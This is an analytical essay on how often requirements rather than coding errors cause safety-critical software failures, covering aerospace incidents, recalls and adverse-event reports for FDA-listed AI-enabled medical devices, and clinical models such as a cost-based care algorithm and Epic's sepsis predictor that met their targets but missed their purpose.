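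Her teams also judged that 16% of the incidents arose from things nobody could reasonably have foreseen. Most of these were among the cases of missing code. If all of them were, excluding them from that category would reduce its share from 40% to 24%. Both judgements are subjective, as Prokop says, but the calculation suggests that hindsight can considerably inflate the share of incidents attributed to requirements without accounting for all of it. Lutz and Mikulski similarly say in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers continue to discover requirements for complicated embedded systems after deployment. A requirement that people could learn only from experience is still missing from the specification, but its absence doesn't show that the original developers were careless.

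The third claim Johnson and Holloway challenge is that requirements errors cause more than 90% of failures in safety-critical systems. They quote it from Ladkin's 1998 analysis of Ariane 5, which attributed it to a study at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) "that has become folklore" and, less certainly, to other researchers. Ladkin may have meant Lutz's study, since she worked at JPL. But her study covered errors found in testing, and she claimed nothing close to requirements causing 90% of failures.

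More careful counts also disagree. Johnson and Holloway compare Vinter, who attributed 24% of more than 1,000 bug reports to requirements, with Beizer, who attributed only 8% of more than 16,000. They doubt that the US government projects in Beizer's data were so much better at requirements than Vinter's commercial ones, and think the difference arose because Beizer used several dozen categories and Vinter only nine. This is plausible, since a more detailed list offers more alternatives for classifying unclear cases, but they did not test it by sorting the same reports under both schemes.

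Vinter's figure also falls to about 5% of all the bugs, close to Wallace and Kuhn's 4%, under a strict definition that counts only missing constraints. These made up 19% of his requirements bugs. Misunderstandings made up 48%, and most of the rest concerned requirements that had changed.

These numbers can become unreliable as people repeat them, even in Johnson and Holloway's account of the HSE study. Their account gives the requirements share as 40% and lists hardware failures, a category that does not appear in FMLink's list, at 26%. The 40% can't come from the 34 incidents, since 13 incidents would be 38% and 14 would be 41%.

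They believe their one example, an engine failure, is typical of a larger class of accidents, but a single case cannot show how often people wrongly blame requirements. Because causes are hard to separate, a study can also underestimate how often requirements are at fault, as Wallace and Kuhn's may have done.

### What the National Research Council could not find

The National Research Council set out to assess how dependable software is and found very little information on the most basic questions. Investigators need the design documents, the program and the logs of what happened, because software leaves no broken parts to examine. Often only the manufacturer has the expertise to understand this material, and it may have a conflict of interest. Detailed public analyses are rare, and most are by academics who had to rely on secondary sources.

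The same report nonetheless says it is well known among software engineers that requirements errors are by far the largest class of problems. In support, it cites Donald MacKenzie's study of fatal accidents, in which bugs accounted for only 3% of the failures due to developers' mistakes. Requirements errors did not necessarily account for the other 97%, since the report names poor human factors design as a second large class, although it considers the two related. The consensus among engineers is some evidence, since many of them have seen failures that never became public, but it can't replace the data the Council found missing.

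### Why the shares differ

| Source | What it counted | Share due to requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wallace and Kuhn | 342 software recalls, none involving death or serious injury | 4% |
| Beizer | More than 16,000 bug reports | 8% |
| Vinter | More than 1,000 bug reports | 24% |
| Prokop | 55 incidents, mostly in aerospace | Up to 40% |
| HSE | 34 control-system incidents | 44% |

Part of the gap between 4% and 44% may arise because specification failures are more likely than other failures to hurt people, as Lutz's comparison suggests. HSE studied incidents, whereas Wallace and Kuhn studied recalls that had caused no deaths or serious injuries, so specification failures would be more common in HSE's sample. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for medical devices.

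Wallace and Kuhn did not have the specifications, so they could recognise a requirements fault only when the firm had more or less admitted it. Accounts of the fault in Mars Climate Orbiter also differ. The official report blamed the failure to use metric units in a file of ground software and recommended training developers to follow the interface specification, which would make this an implementation failure. Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, confirms that the project had such a specification. But according to Leveson, the journalist James Oberg claimed that JPL never specified the units, in which case the specification was at fault. The developers said that an earlier team had included the conversion factor in an equation but had not made it easy to notice. Someone with the specification could at least check whether it stated the units.

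Even when people agree on the facts, they can classify an accident differently. Ariane 5 reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a function the new rocket did not need. This function converted the rocket's horizontal velocity into a whole number. The velocity was too large for the memory set aside for that number, and the resulting overflow led the computers to shut down.

Wallace and Kuhn classify an unclear fault by where the program went wrong. They list overflow under calculation, so the Ariane 5 fault would not add to their 4%. Prokop also codes it as a programming error with no missing code. Ladkin instead traced the fault back to the first mistake and called it a requirements error, because nobody had carried the limit on velocity over into the Ariane 5 requirements. The two-link test supports Ladkin's classification if the program met its Ariane 4 specification, since it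 relied on an assumption that was true of Ariane 4 but not of Ariane 5.

The choice of rule has a large effect in a small sample. If Mars Polar Lander counts as a requirements failure among Leveson's five accidents, and Titan, SOHO and Mars Climate Orbiter do not, the share of requirements failures is 20% under the first rule and 40% under the second.

HSE's 44% counts only primary causes, but an HSE inspector quoted in the trade magazine Operations Engineer said of a study of around 100 serious incidents that "there is always more than one cause". The specification may therefore have contributed to more than 44% of the 34 incidents.

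The results also depend on whether researchers count recalls, incidents or bugs. Suppose that a pump is recalled after a missing daily limit causes seven overdoses, and nine other pumps are recalled for coding errors that caused one overdose each. The specification failure accounts for one of the ten recalls, or 10%, but 7 of the 16 incidents, or 44%. Its share of incidents could just as easily be smaller than its share of recalls, if one of the coding errors had caused the seven overdoses instead. The choice of what to count may matter less for HSE's figure, since industrial control systems are often built for a single plant.

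The last difference is whether the studies include hardware and operation, which has two effects that roughly cancel out. Wallace and Kuhn looked only at software faults, but 14 of HSE's 34 incidents came from installation, operation, maintenance or later changes. Without those, specification accounts for 15 of the remaining 20 incidents, or 75%. But HSE also seems to have counted missing backups and safety devices as specification failures, and many of these would have been hardware. If only a quarter of the 15 specification incidents concerned the system's function, about 4 would remain, compared with 5 for design and implementation. Specification's share would then be 4 out of 9, or 44% again, but that is far too few incidents to rely on.

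Of these factors, only the treatment of unclear cases could explain the whole gap by itself, because Wallace and Kuhn's data are consistent with any figure from 4% to 74%. The gap could therefore exist even if medical devices and factory control systems fail in similar ways, although they might fail very differently.

### Applying the findings to medical devices

The percentages from other industries are a poor guide to medical devices, partly because a share depends on how well developers prevent the other kind of failure. Suppose that developers in two industries each make 50 specification errors and 200 coding errors, and that none of the specification errors is caught before sale. One industry catches 95% of its coding errors and the other catches 75%:

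50 / (50 + 10) = 83%

50 / (50 + 50) = 50%

An industry with few coding errors can have a much higher share of specification failures than one with many, even if its developers are no worse at writing specifications. Aviation may be more like the first industry and medical devices more like the second. The National Research Council reported in 2007 that avionics software had an excellent safety record under a demanding certification process, while medical software generally had no uniform standards or certification. But the difference in coding errors may be smaller than this suggests, since the Council also cites a comparison that found many serious, safety-related defects in certified avionics software.

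The mechanisms of failure seem to apply across industries more than the percentages do. Medical device firms also reuse software, and an assumption about adult patients can fail in a pump for children, as an assumption about Ariane 4 failed on Ariane 5. Several aircraft accidents have involved "mode confusion", where the software worked as designed but not as the pilots expected. The implanted pump with ambiguous hours and minutes fields failed in much the same way. The problem may be worse in medicine, because pilots train on particular aircraft, whereas a nurse may use several models of pump and some patients use their devices at home.

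HSE's finding about missing safety devices probably also applies to medical equipment, at least to machines that can deliver a fatal dose. It supports adding independent protection whether the first error is in the specification or the code.

Security is an important exception to the view that coding errors are a minor cause. According to the National Research Council, the overwhelming majority of reported security vulnerabilities in software products are at the implementation level. The council attributes this partly to earlier decisions, such as choosing a programming language that allows these errors. As more devices connect to hospital networks and phones, security recalls could increase the share of recalls caused by implementation failures, even if specifications do not improve.

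## Recalls and adverse events of AI-enabled devices

The FDA compiles a public list of authorised devices that use artificial intelligence by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the list had at least 1,357 devices by late 2025, twice as many as the agency had authorised through 2022.

Machine learning is often a small part of the device. A CT scanner can be on the list because one of its functions uses machine learning, although its motors, X-ray tube and most of its code could be found in any scanner. If the maker recalls that scanner because its table sticks, the recall counts as one of an AI-enabled device even though the fault has nothing to do with AI. Even in software sold on its own, machine learning may do only one step. HeartFlow's program uses deep learning to trace the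 coronary arteries on a CT scan, then calculates the blood flow through them with a physics model.

### Four counts of the recalls

Four groups of researchers have searched for recalls of the listed devices. Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked up 950 devices in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Lin, Jain and colleagues searched in the same month, but only for 691 devices authorised by July 2023 (*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Ren, Zheng and colleagues followed 903 devices until the end of August 2024 (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Chen and colleagues' AI group contains 878 devices, all from the 510(k) route (*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled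 Medical Device Recalls*).

| Study | Devices examined | Devices recalled | Recalls counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 182 |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | 113 |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | Only the time to recall |
| Chen and colleagues | 878 | Not given | 162 |

The number of recalls depends heavily on what counts as one recall. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number and a device separately, so a single software fault in three scanner models could count three times. The US health department, which includes the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm their numbers.

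Differences in the samples explain less than one might expect. If Lee's and Lin's groups had matched devices to recalls in the same way, the 259 extra devices in Lee's sample would have to account for 20 extra recalled devices:

20 / 259 = 7.7%

Most of these devices had probably been on sale for little more than a year, and Lee's group estimates that only 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year. The two groups therefore probably used different matching rules. Lin's group linked devices to recalls by authorisation number, which could miss a recall filed under an earlier or later authorisation of the same product.

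In Lin and colleagues' data, one device had 27 of the 113 recalls, and the four devices with the most recalls together had 54 (48%). Any breakdown of these recalls by cause therefore partly reflects a few products.

Lee's group also found that 79 of the 182 recalls (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. Short follow-up could explain some of this, because a device cleared in 2023 had no time to have a late recall. But in their estimates that allow for follow-up, the risk of a first recall still fell over time, from 3.4% in the first year to about 1.6% a year over the next two years and about 0.9% a year over the two after that. A defect that leads to a recall so soon was probably there when the device went on sale, and could have been in either the specification or the code.

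### Symptoms and cause codes

All three groups that sorted the recalls by cause found many that seem relevant to AI, but they used different categories. Lee's group classified 109 of the 182 recalls (60%) as diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 as delay or loss of function. Most of the rest involved physical or biochemical hazards. Lin's group attributed 85 of 113 recalls (75%) to software.

In Chen and colleagues' AI group, 68 of the 162 recalls (42%) have the root-cause code "software design", and 75 (46%) have a software code of any kind. Firms were still investigating another 37 (23%). Without those, 75 of 125 recalls (60%) have a software code, which is closer to Lin's figure. The remaining gap may arise because Lin and colleagues worked from the reasons for the recalls, while the FDA often gives software problems other codes, such as "device design".

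These shares are far higher than the 9% of all 510(k) recalls that are coded as software recalls. The difference is not surprising, because every device on the list contains software, while 510(k) recalls also include products such as hip implants and syringes, most of which do not. It doesn't show that machine learning makes software less reliable.

The category "diagnostic or measurement error" describes a symptom, so it does not imply that a learned model made a wrong diagnosis. A scanner that flips an image left to right can cause a diagnostic error, and so can a badly made chemical reagent.

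Chen's group also attributes many of these recalls to implicit assumptions in the algorithm's design, such as those about doses or diagnostic thresholds. These would be specification failures. But the group counted cause codes, which cannot show what the developers assumed, and left a closer reading of the individual recalls to future work.

### Reading the recall texts

Lin's group published a short example of a recall for each of the 40 recalled devices. Here is a rough sorting of those examples by the part of the device that seems to have failed:

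| What failed | Devices | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware, materials or reagents | 14 | A cracked probe handle; lubricating grease that leaves marks on head scans; low battery life |
| Ordinary software around the model | 17 | Flipped images; a scan from another patient; slow start-up; lost data |
| Labels or paperwork | 2 | Missing precautions; poorly documented quality procedures |
| Possibly the learned model | 7 | Low sensitivity; incorrect measurements; unintended video frames that distorted an estimate |

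The last row includes every example of a wrong dose, measurement or finding with no other obvious cause. This count is generous, because one of the seven is a software error that underestimated a radiation dose, and such calculations often use conventional physics. None of the seven descriptions mentions a learned model, so anywhere from 0 to 7 of the 40 devices (at most 18%) could have had a recall due to the model.

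The best candidate is a device with low sensitivity, meaning it missed too many patients with the disease. Even here the two-link test is inconclusive. The developers may have set the sensitivity target too low or tested the model on patients unlike those in hospitals, and either would be a specification failure. Or the model may have been good enough but received damaged images because of a coding error.

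These examples are only a sample. The device with 27 recalls has a single line in the table, and its other recalls may have had different causes. Another reader might also classify a few examples differently, but would have to reclassify many to make the learned model the main reason for these recalls.

The wording of a recall can wrongly suggest that a device's algorithm failed. In October 2025, the maker of DermaSensor, a device that helps doctors assess suspicious skin lesions, recalled it because it might "not meet specifications", leading to incorrect results or delayed referrals, according to RecallCheck's *FDA Recall #Z-0583-2026* (2025). The notice lists a single software version and only 9 affected units out of 343. Units with the same software should have the same model, so a fault in a few of them points to hardware or production rather than the diagnostic algorithm.

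Companies recall some devices for reasons other than a malfunction. The Canadian firm Diagnos recalled its retinal analysis software in 2022 because some AI-based features may have lacked the right market approval, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall* (2022).

Recalls also varied by type of product. In Ren's data, makers had recalled 29 of the 239 devices that combined software with hardware (12.1%) and 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%). *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, an analysis by the consultancy Hardian Health, found 55 recalls of standalone AI software, 45 of them involving radiotherapy planning. It found no recalls or adverse event reports for ten other product categories, which cover 244 devices and include triage and cancer detection.

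These 244 devices have very likely made at least one serious mistake. Hardian notes that even an algorithm with 95% accuracy is wrong 5% of the time, and suspects that neither users nor makers report the errors. Hardian's count of zero may also be partly due to how it searched. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found two adverse event reports in one of the same ten categories, software that flags urgent scans.

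The near absence of recalls for learned models could mean that the models rarely fail or that their failures rarely lead to recalls. A cracked handle is visibly broken, but if a model misses a tumour, the radiologist and the maker may both treat it as one of the misses that any such program will make.

The FDA can also deal with a problem without a recall, in which case a study of recalls would not count it. In a letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, the FDA warned about programs that flag brain scans showing a blocked large artery. Some of these programs are not designed or tested to check every large artery in the brain, and the FDA was concerned that providers might not know this. If a doctor relies on a program to check an artery outside its intended use, the patient's stroke can go unnoticed even though the program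 meets its specification.

### What adverse event reports add

Adverse event reports describe what happened to patients, so they might reveal failures that never led to a recall, but most reports about AI-enabled devices also contain little information about the AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list, and at least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. In 2024, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports about AI-enabled devices. They judged that 108 were potentially related to AI and that 148 contained too little information to tell.

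The most detailed classification covers 266 reports that the FDA received between 2015 and October 2021. The researchers first checked that each of the 25 devices involved really used machine learning. They then asked where the problem arose:

| Source of the problem | Reports | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting data into the device | 218 | 82% |
| The device's own processing | 28 | 11% |
| Mistakes in operating the device | 11 | 4% |
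| Use for something it was not meant to do | 7 | 3% |

The other two reports fall outside these rows or into smaller groups. Of the 28 processing problems, 25 were wrong or inaccurate results from an algorithm, though not necessarily one that used machine learning.

One mammography machine produced 184 of the 266 reports, many of them about mechanical problems such as parts moving without a command. Algorithm errors accounted for 25 reports, and none of the ones the researchers describe came from this machine. If the same is true of the rest, excluding the machine raises the share of algorithm errors from 9% of all reports to 30% of the remaining 82.

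In the same data, patients came to harm in 10 of the 18 reports about use (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 about device problems (13%). Reports about use were about four times as likely to involve harm (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 7). Problems with use are often specification failures, because they can arise when a designer makes false assumptions about users.

Five of these reports concerned a consumer heart monitor that displayed "normal sinus rhythm" while the user was having a heart attack. The monitor was designed to detect irregular rhythms, and the rhythm can be normal during a heart attack, so the software may have been correct every time. But users took the message to mean that nothing was wrong with their hearts, and at least one delayed seeking care.

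The fourfold difference is probably too large. A maker must report a dangerous malfunction even if nobody was hurt, but if a nurse presses the wrong button and no harm follows, there may be no report. Harmless user mistakes would then be missing from the data, which would make use problems look more dangerous than they are. Although use problems were more dangerous per report, device problems caused 33 of the 43 harmful events.

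Babic and colleagues studied a larger set of 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, most of which concerned just two products. A machine that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports and a blood glucose monitor for 275, or 63% between them. (They also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. Their own table contradicts this, since the four largest product categories together contain only 82%.)

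Many of the microbe reports describe misidentifications, apparently because the machine compares each sample with an incomplete library of known profiles. This resembles a specification failure, since the program can perform the comparison correctly and still give the wrong answer. Many of the glucose reports, by contrast, describe problems caused by users, for example by using expired test strips.

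The reports are also unreliable about harm. Two of the 943 are labeled "death", but in both cases, according to the text, the device was not involved. In another case, HeartFlow's analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent heart treatment. The maker investigated and blamed a human analyst, not the software, but the event remains in the database as an injury.

Babic and colleagues identify a deeper problem with reports about single patients. Suppose a program gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This does not show that the program is faulty, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the program is clearly faulty. But perhaps no single doctor sees enough of these patients to notice, and none of the 70 wrong predictions looks like a malfunction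 on its own.

### Two disputed devices

Reuters describes TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its record appears to have become much worse after its maker added AI in 2021. In the about three years that TruDi was on the market before then, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards, the FDA received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injury reports allege that the system misled surgeons about the position of their instruments.

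This comparison is suggestive, but the number of operations may also have grown, and nobody has published a rate per operation. The machine-learning part of TruDi identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon chooses. A wrong instrument position could come from that software or from the tracking equipment that the system already had. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused the injuries.

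One of two lawsuits filed by patients who had strokes alleges that the firm accepted a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' allegations. If this allegation is true, software that reached 80% accuracy would have met its specification, and the dispute would be about whether that target was safe for operations near a major artery.

In the other case, at least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one, that some of the others involved the display of data, and that no patient was harmed. It also says in its product literature that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. A missed rhythm may therefore be within the specification, provided misses are no more frequent than Medtronic has allowed for.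 Sixteen reports are not enough to tell whether misses exceed that rate, because the monitors may have caught thousands of other events.

### Clinical validation and the odds of recall

The most widely reported finding about these recalls is that devices without reported clinical validation, which tests a device's performance on patient data, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee's group classified each device by whether the FDA's public summary reported no validation, a test on existing data or a prospective trial, in which researchers collect new data.

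The odds are the chance of a recall divided by the chance of no recall. Suppose, for illustration, that makers recall 4% of validated devices. The odds are 4/96, or 0.042. For a similar device without validation, they would be

2.8 × 0.042 = 0.117

which corresponds to a 10.4% chance of a recall.

Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told MedTech Dive that the lack of clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls" and that the vast majority of the recalled devices had not been through clinical trials. But the same is true of AI-enabled devices in general. In Lin's sample, only 6 of 691 reported data from a randomised trial. The odds ratio is better evidence because it compares recalled devices with others, but it cannot show what caused the difference.

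Ren's group found a similar pattern in its raw data:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Devices without a clinical study were recalled at three times the rate of devices with one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other features of the devices. For a typical device with no reported problems, their model estimates a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, a ratio of about 1.3.

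Part of this reduction comes from the model itself, which deliberately pulls weak associations towards zero. But the mix of products could also explain a lot. Suppose that clinical studies make no difference, and that recall rates depend only on whether a device includes hardware (12.1%) or is software alone (2.1%). If 57% of the devices without a study include hardware, compared with 5% of those with a study, their recall rates would be

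2.1% + 57% × 10.0% = 7.8%

2.1% + 5% × 10.0% = 2.6%

These are exactly the rates in the table. Ren's group did not publish the real mix, which is probably less extreme, but a smaller imbalance could still explain much of the gap.

### The 80% threshold

Ren's group reports hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any given time, a device not yet recalled is twice as likely to be recalled as a comparable device. For devices with missing information about clinical studies, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52 (the range that, under the model, has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio). It was 3.33 (0.97 to 10.71) for devices with reported usage problems, meaning that someone had not used the device as the maker expected.

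Both intervals include a hazard ratio of 1, which would mean no association. The researchers still counted both as evidence of higher risk, because they required only an 80% probability that the hazard ratio was above 1. A 95% interval entirely above 1 would require a probability of at least 97.5%.

In a simple analysis, a variable with no real effect would pass an 80% threshold by chance about 20% of the time in each direction, or 40% in all. With 30 such variables, about 12 would pass. The model pulls estimates towards zero, which should reduce this number, but 11 associations passed in the study, and only two had intervals that excluded 1. One was for devices that combine software with hardware, and the other was for devices that appeared only in a database of European safety notices.

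According to the model, devices with reported temperature problems had less than half the usual hazard of recall. Of the 11 associations, this one is hard to believe, because only ten devices had such reports and there is no obvious reason why overheating would protect a device from recall.

The result for usage problems is stronger than the one for missing information, since its interval only just includes 1, but it may not be specific to usage problems. Makers had recalled 12 of the 31 devices with usage reports (39%), compared with 3.6% of the rest. They had also recalled 5 of the 16 devices with reports in the category "no identified device or problem" (31%). Devices with reports of almost any kind therefore seem more likely to have been recalled, perhaps because widely used devices have more reports and more recalls.

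The researchers also used all reports up to August 2024, apparently including those filed after a recall, which could not have predicted it. Their European data consist of notices in which manufacturers tell users about corrective actions, so a notice may describe the same event as a recall rather than predict it.

Among the recalled devices in the study, 12 had reports of usage problems at some point, 11 had reports of software problems and 10 had reports of faulty output. These counts don't show what triggered the recalls, so they don't support the summary's claim that usage problems "most often triggered recalls". In Chen's AI group, only 2 of the 162 recalls are coded "use error".

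### What missing validation indicates

If devices without clinical validation have more recalls because their specifications are wrong, a clinical study should have been able to catch the faults. A study could plausibly have caught a model's low sensitivity, but is much less likely to have caught grease on a scanner, a cracked handle or a missing precaution on a label. Since at most 7 of Lin's 40 examples could concern the learned model, better validation of models could probably have prevented only a minority of the recalls.

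Some of the ordinary software faults may also have been specification failures. For example, the developers may not have specified what should happen when a hospital's network drops out. A trial in a working hospital might have revealed this omission, but tests on stored data usually would not. Among recalled devices, those with prospective trials averaged 2.0 recalls, those tested on existing data averaged 1.9, and those with no reported validation averaged 3.4. These averages leave out devices that were never recalled, so they are weak evidence of how well each kind of validation prevents recalls.

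Whether a maker is public or private seems to matter more than validation. Public companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's sample but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They had about 33 recalls per 100 devices, compared with 3 for private companies. After adjustment, public companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these firms to launch products too quickly. But public companies may also sell more scanners and other complicated machines, have more customers who can find faults, and have larger departments that know when to file a recall.

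Lee's group adjusted for the type of company, which Ren's group did not, but left out whether a device included hardware. Ren's group adjusted for hardware, which had one of the strongest associations with recall in its data. Neither group adjusted for the number of devices in use.

Both studies also depend on what makers chose to publish. A firm may have done a validation that is missing from the FDA's summary, and a reported study may have been poor. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, from which Ren's group took its sample, found clinical studies for 13 of the 43 recalled devices, but design details for only 4 of those 13.

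Missing validation is therefore probably more a sign of certain makers and products than of specification failures (moderate confidence). It could still have some direct effect, but that effect might not come through better specifications, because a clinical study can also reveal coding errors while staff use the device on real patients.

Researchers could test whether missing validation leads to specification failures by sorting the recall texts by cause, without knowing which devices had been validated, and then comparing the causes for validated and unvalidated devices. If it does, unvalidated devices should have more recalls for poor clinical performance or misunderstood results, but no more than usual for cracked handles and weak batteries. If they have more recalls of every kind, the maker or the type of product is the more likely explanation. Lin's group has put its data online, so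 a first attempt would mean reading only 113 recalls.

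## Learned systems that passed their tests and missed their purpose

Recall notices for AI-enabled devices rarely attribute the problem to the learned model, so they are little help in understanding how such models fail. Field evaluations are more useful because researchers test a model on patients whose data wasn't used to develop it, and they often know what it was trained to predict. Some of these models predicted their intended outcome well but still failed patients, because it was the wrong outcome to predict or the patients differed from those in the development data.

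### Where the specification lies

Suppose a firm wants to warn nurses when a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Nobody writes out rules for recognising it. The developers make a series of choices instead:

- The training data, meaning which hospitals, years and patients the records come from.
- The label, which is the outcome the model learns to predict, such as a billing code for sepsis.
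- The loss function, a formula that scores the model's errors during training. It might count a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm.
- The decision threshold, which is the score at which an alarm sounds.
- The intended use, such as adults on general wards.

Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its errors, as measured by the loss function, are small. These choices and a performance target are the closest thing a learned system has to a specification. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) apply Zave and Jackson's scheme to such systems. They treat changes to the data, the model's configuration and the thresholds as changes to the specification, S, and warn that the assumptions, D, often stay implicit. Two assumptions behind the sepsis alarm are that next year's patients will resemble those in the training records and that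 billing codes identify the patients who had sepsis.

### What a held-out test can show

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data and test the finished model on it. A good score on this test shows that the model can reproduce the labels for patients like those it was trained on. It can't show that the labels were right for the purpose, because the test data was labeled in the same way as the training data.

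A model can also pass its test by using clues that will be missing in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin cancer model that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks would help just as much on held-out photographs from the same clinics, but not on a patient no doctor had examined yet.

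In their own experiments, on a different problem, they trained 100 versions of a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The versions differed only in the random numbers used in training. All 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on one standard test, so that test gave developers almost no basis for choosing between them. Their scores varied far more on tests designed to defeat shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words.

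D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in medical imaging. Among models for diagnosing skin conditions, accuracy on one of four skin types varied more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03). They call this result exploratory. With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that extreme about 11% of the time, so this is weaker evidence than the language experiment.

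### The same classifier in two clinics

Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity, so it detects 90% of patients with a disease, and 90% specificity, so it correctly clears 90% of patients without it. Two clinics each use it on 1,000 patients:

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
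| Share of alarms that are correct | 180/260 = 69% | 18/116 = 16% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. In general, if p is the share of patients with the disease,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The same code meets a specification of "90% sensitivity and 90% specificity" in both clinics. If the requirement is that most alarms should be correct, the classifier fails in the second clinic because the developers assumed the disease would be common. For 69% of alarms to be correct there, as in the first clinic, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.2%.

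### Cost as a stand-in for need

US health systems have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for care programmes with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the algorithm's scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

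The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's medical spending for the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to average $35,541 in medical costs and White patients $34,059. Testing its predictions against costs in held-out data would therefore have revealed little wrong.

But the algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of conditions, perhaps because they faced barriers to getting care or had less trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated their need. By the two-link test, the model met its specification, but the assumption that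 equally expensive patients are equally sick was false.

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the patients' actual health during the year, which no algorithm could know in advance. In a more realistic experiment, they trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. A better label would therefore help a lot, though probably less than the simulation suggests.

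The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed the label to a mixture of health and cost but kept the same data and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' review corrected very little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from each risk level.

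Cost had some merit as a label, since one aim of the programme was to save money. A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from extra care, which the study did not test. The benefit each patient would get might be a better label still, but it is much harder to measure than cost or illness.

### Epic's first sepsis model

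Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, of which 7% involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. An AUC of 0.63 means that, given a random hospitalisation with sepsis and a random one without, the model scores the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

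*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sepsis prediction model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at an alarm threshold of 6. Out of 1,000 hospitalisations, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would catch 23 of these and raise about 170 false alarms.

Much of the trouble seems to have come from how Epic defined sepsis for the model. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, published by the University of Michigan's IHPI, the researcher Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore score well partly by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, when an alarm is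 of little use. Kamran and colleagues later found that its AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when they counted only predictions made before treatment began.

Singh says that the two groups defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients. He does not think Epic's own analysis was wrong. If he is right, the model may have met its specification in Epic's tests and failed mainly on the second link.

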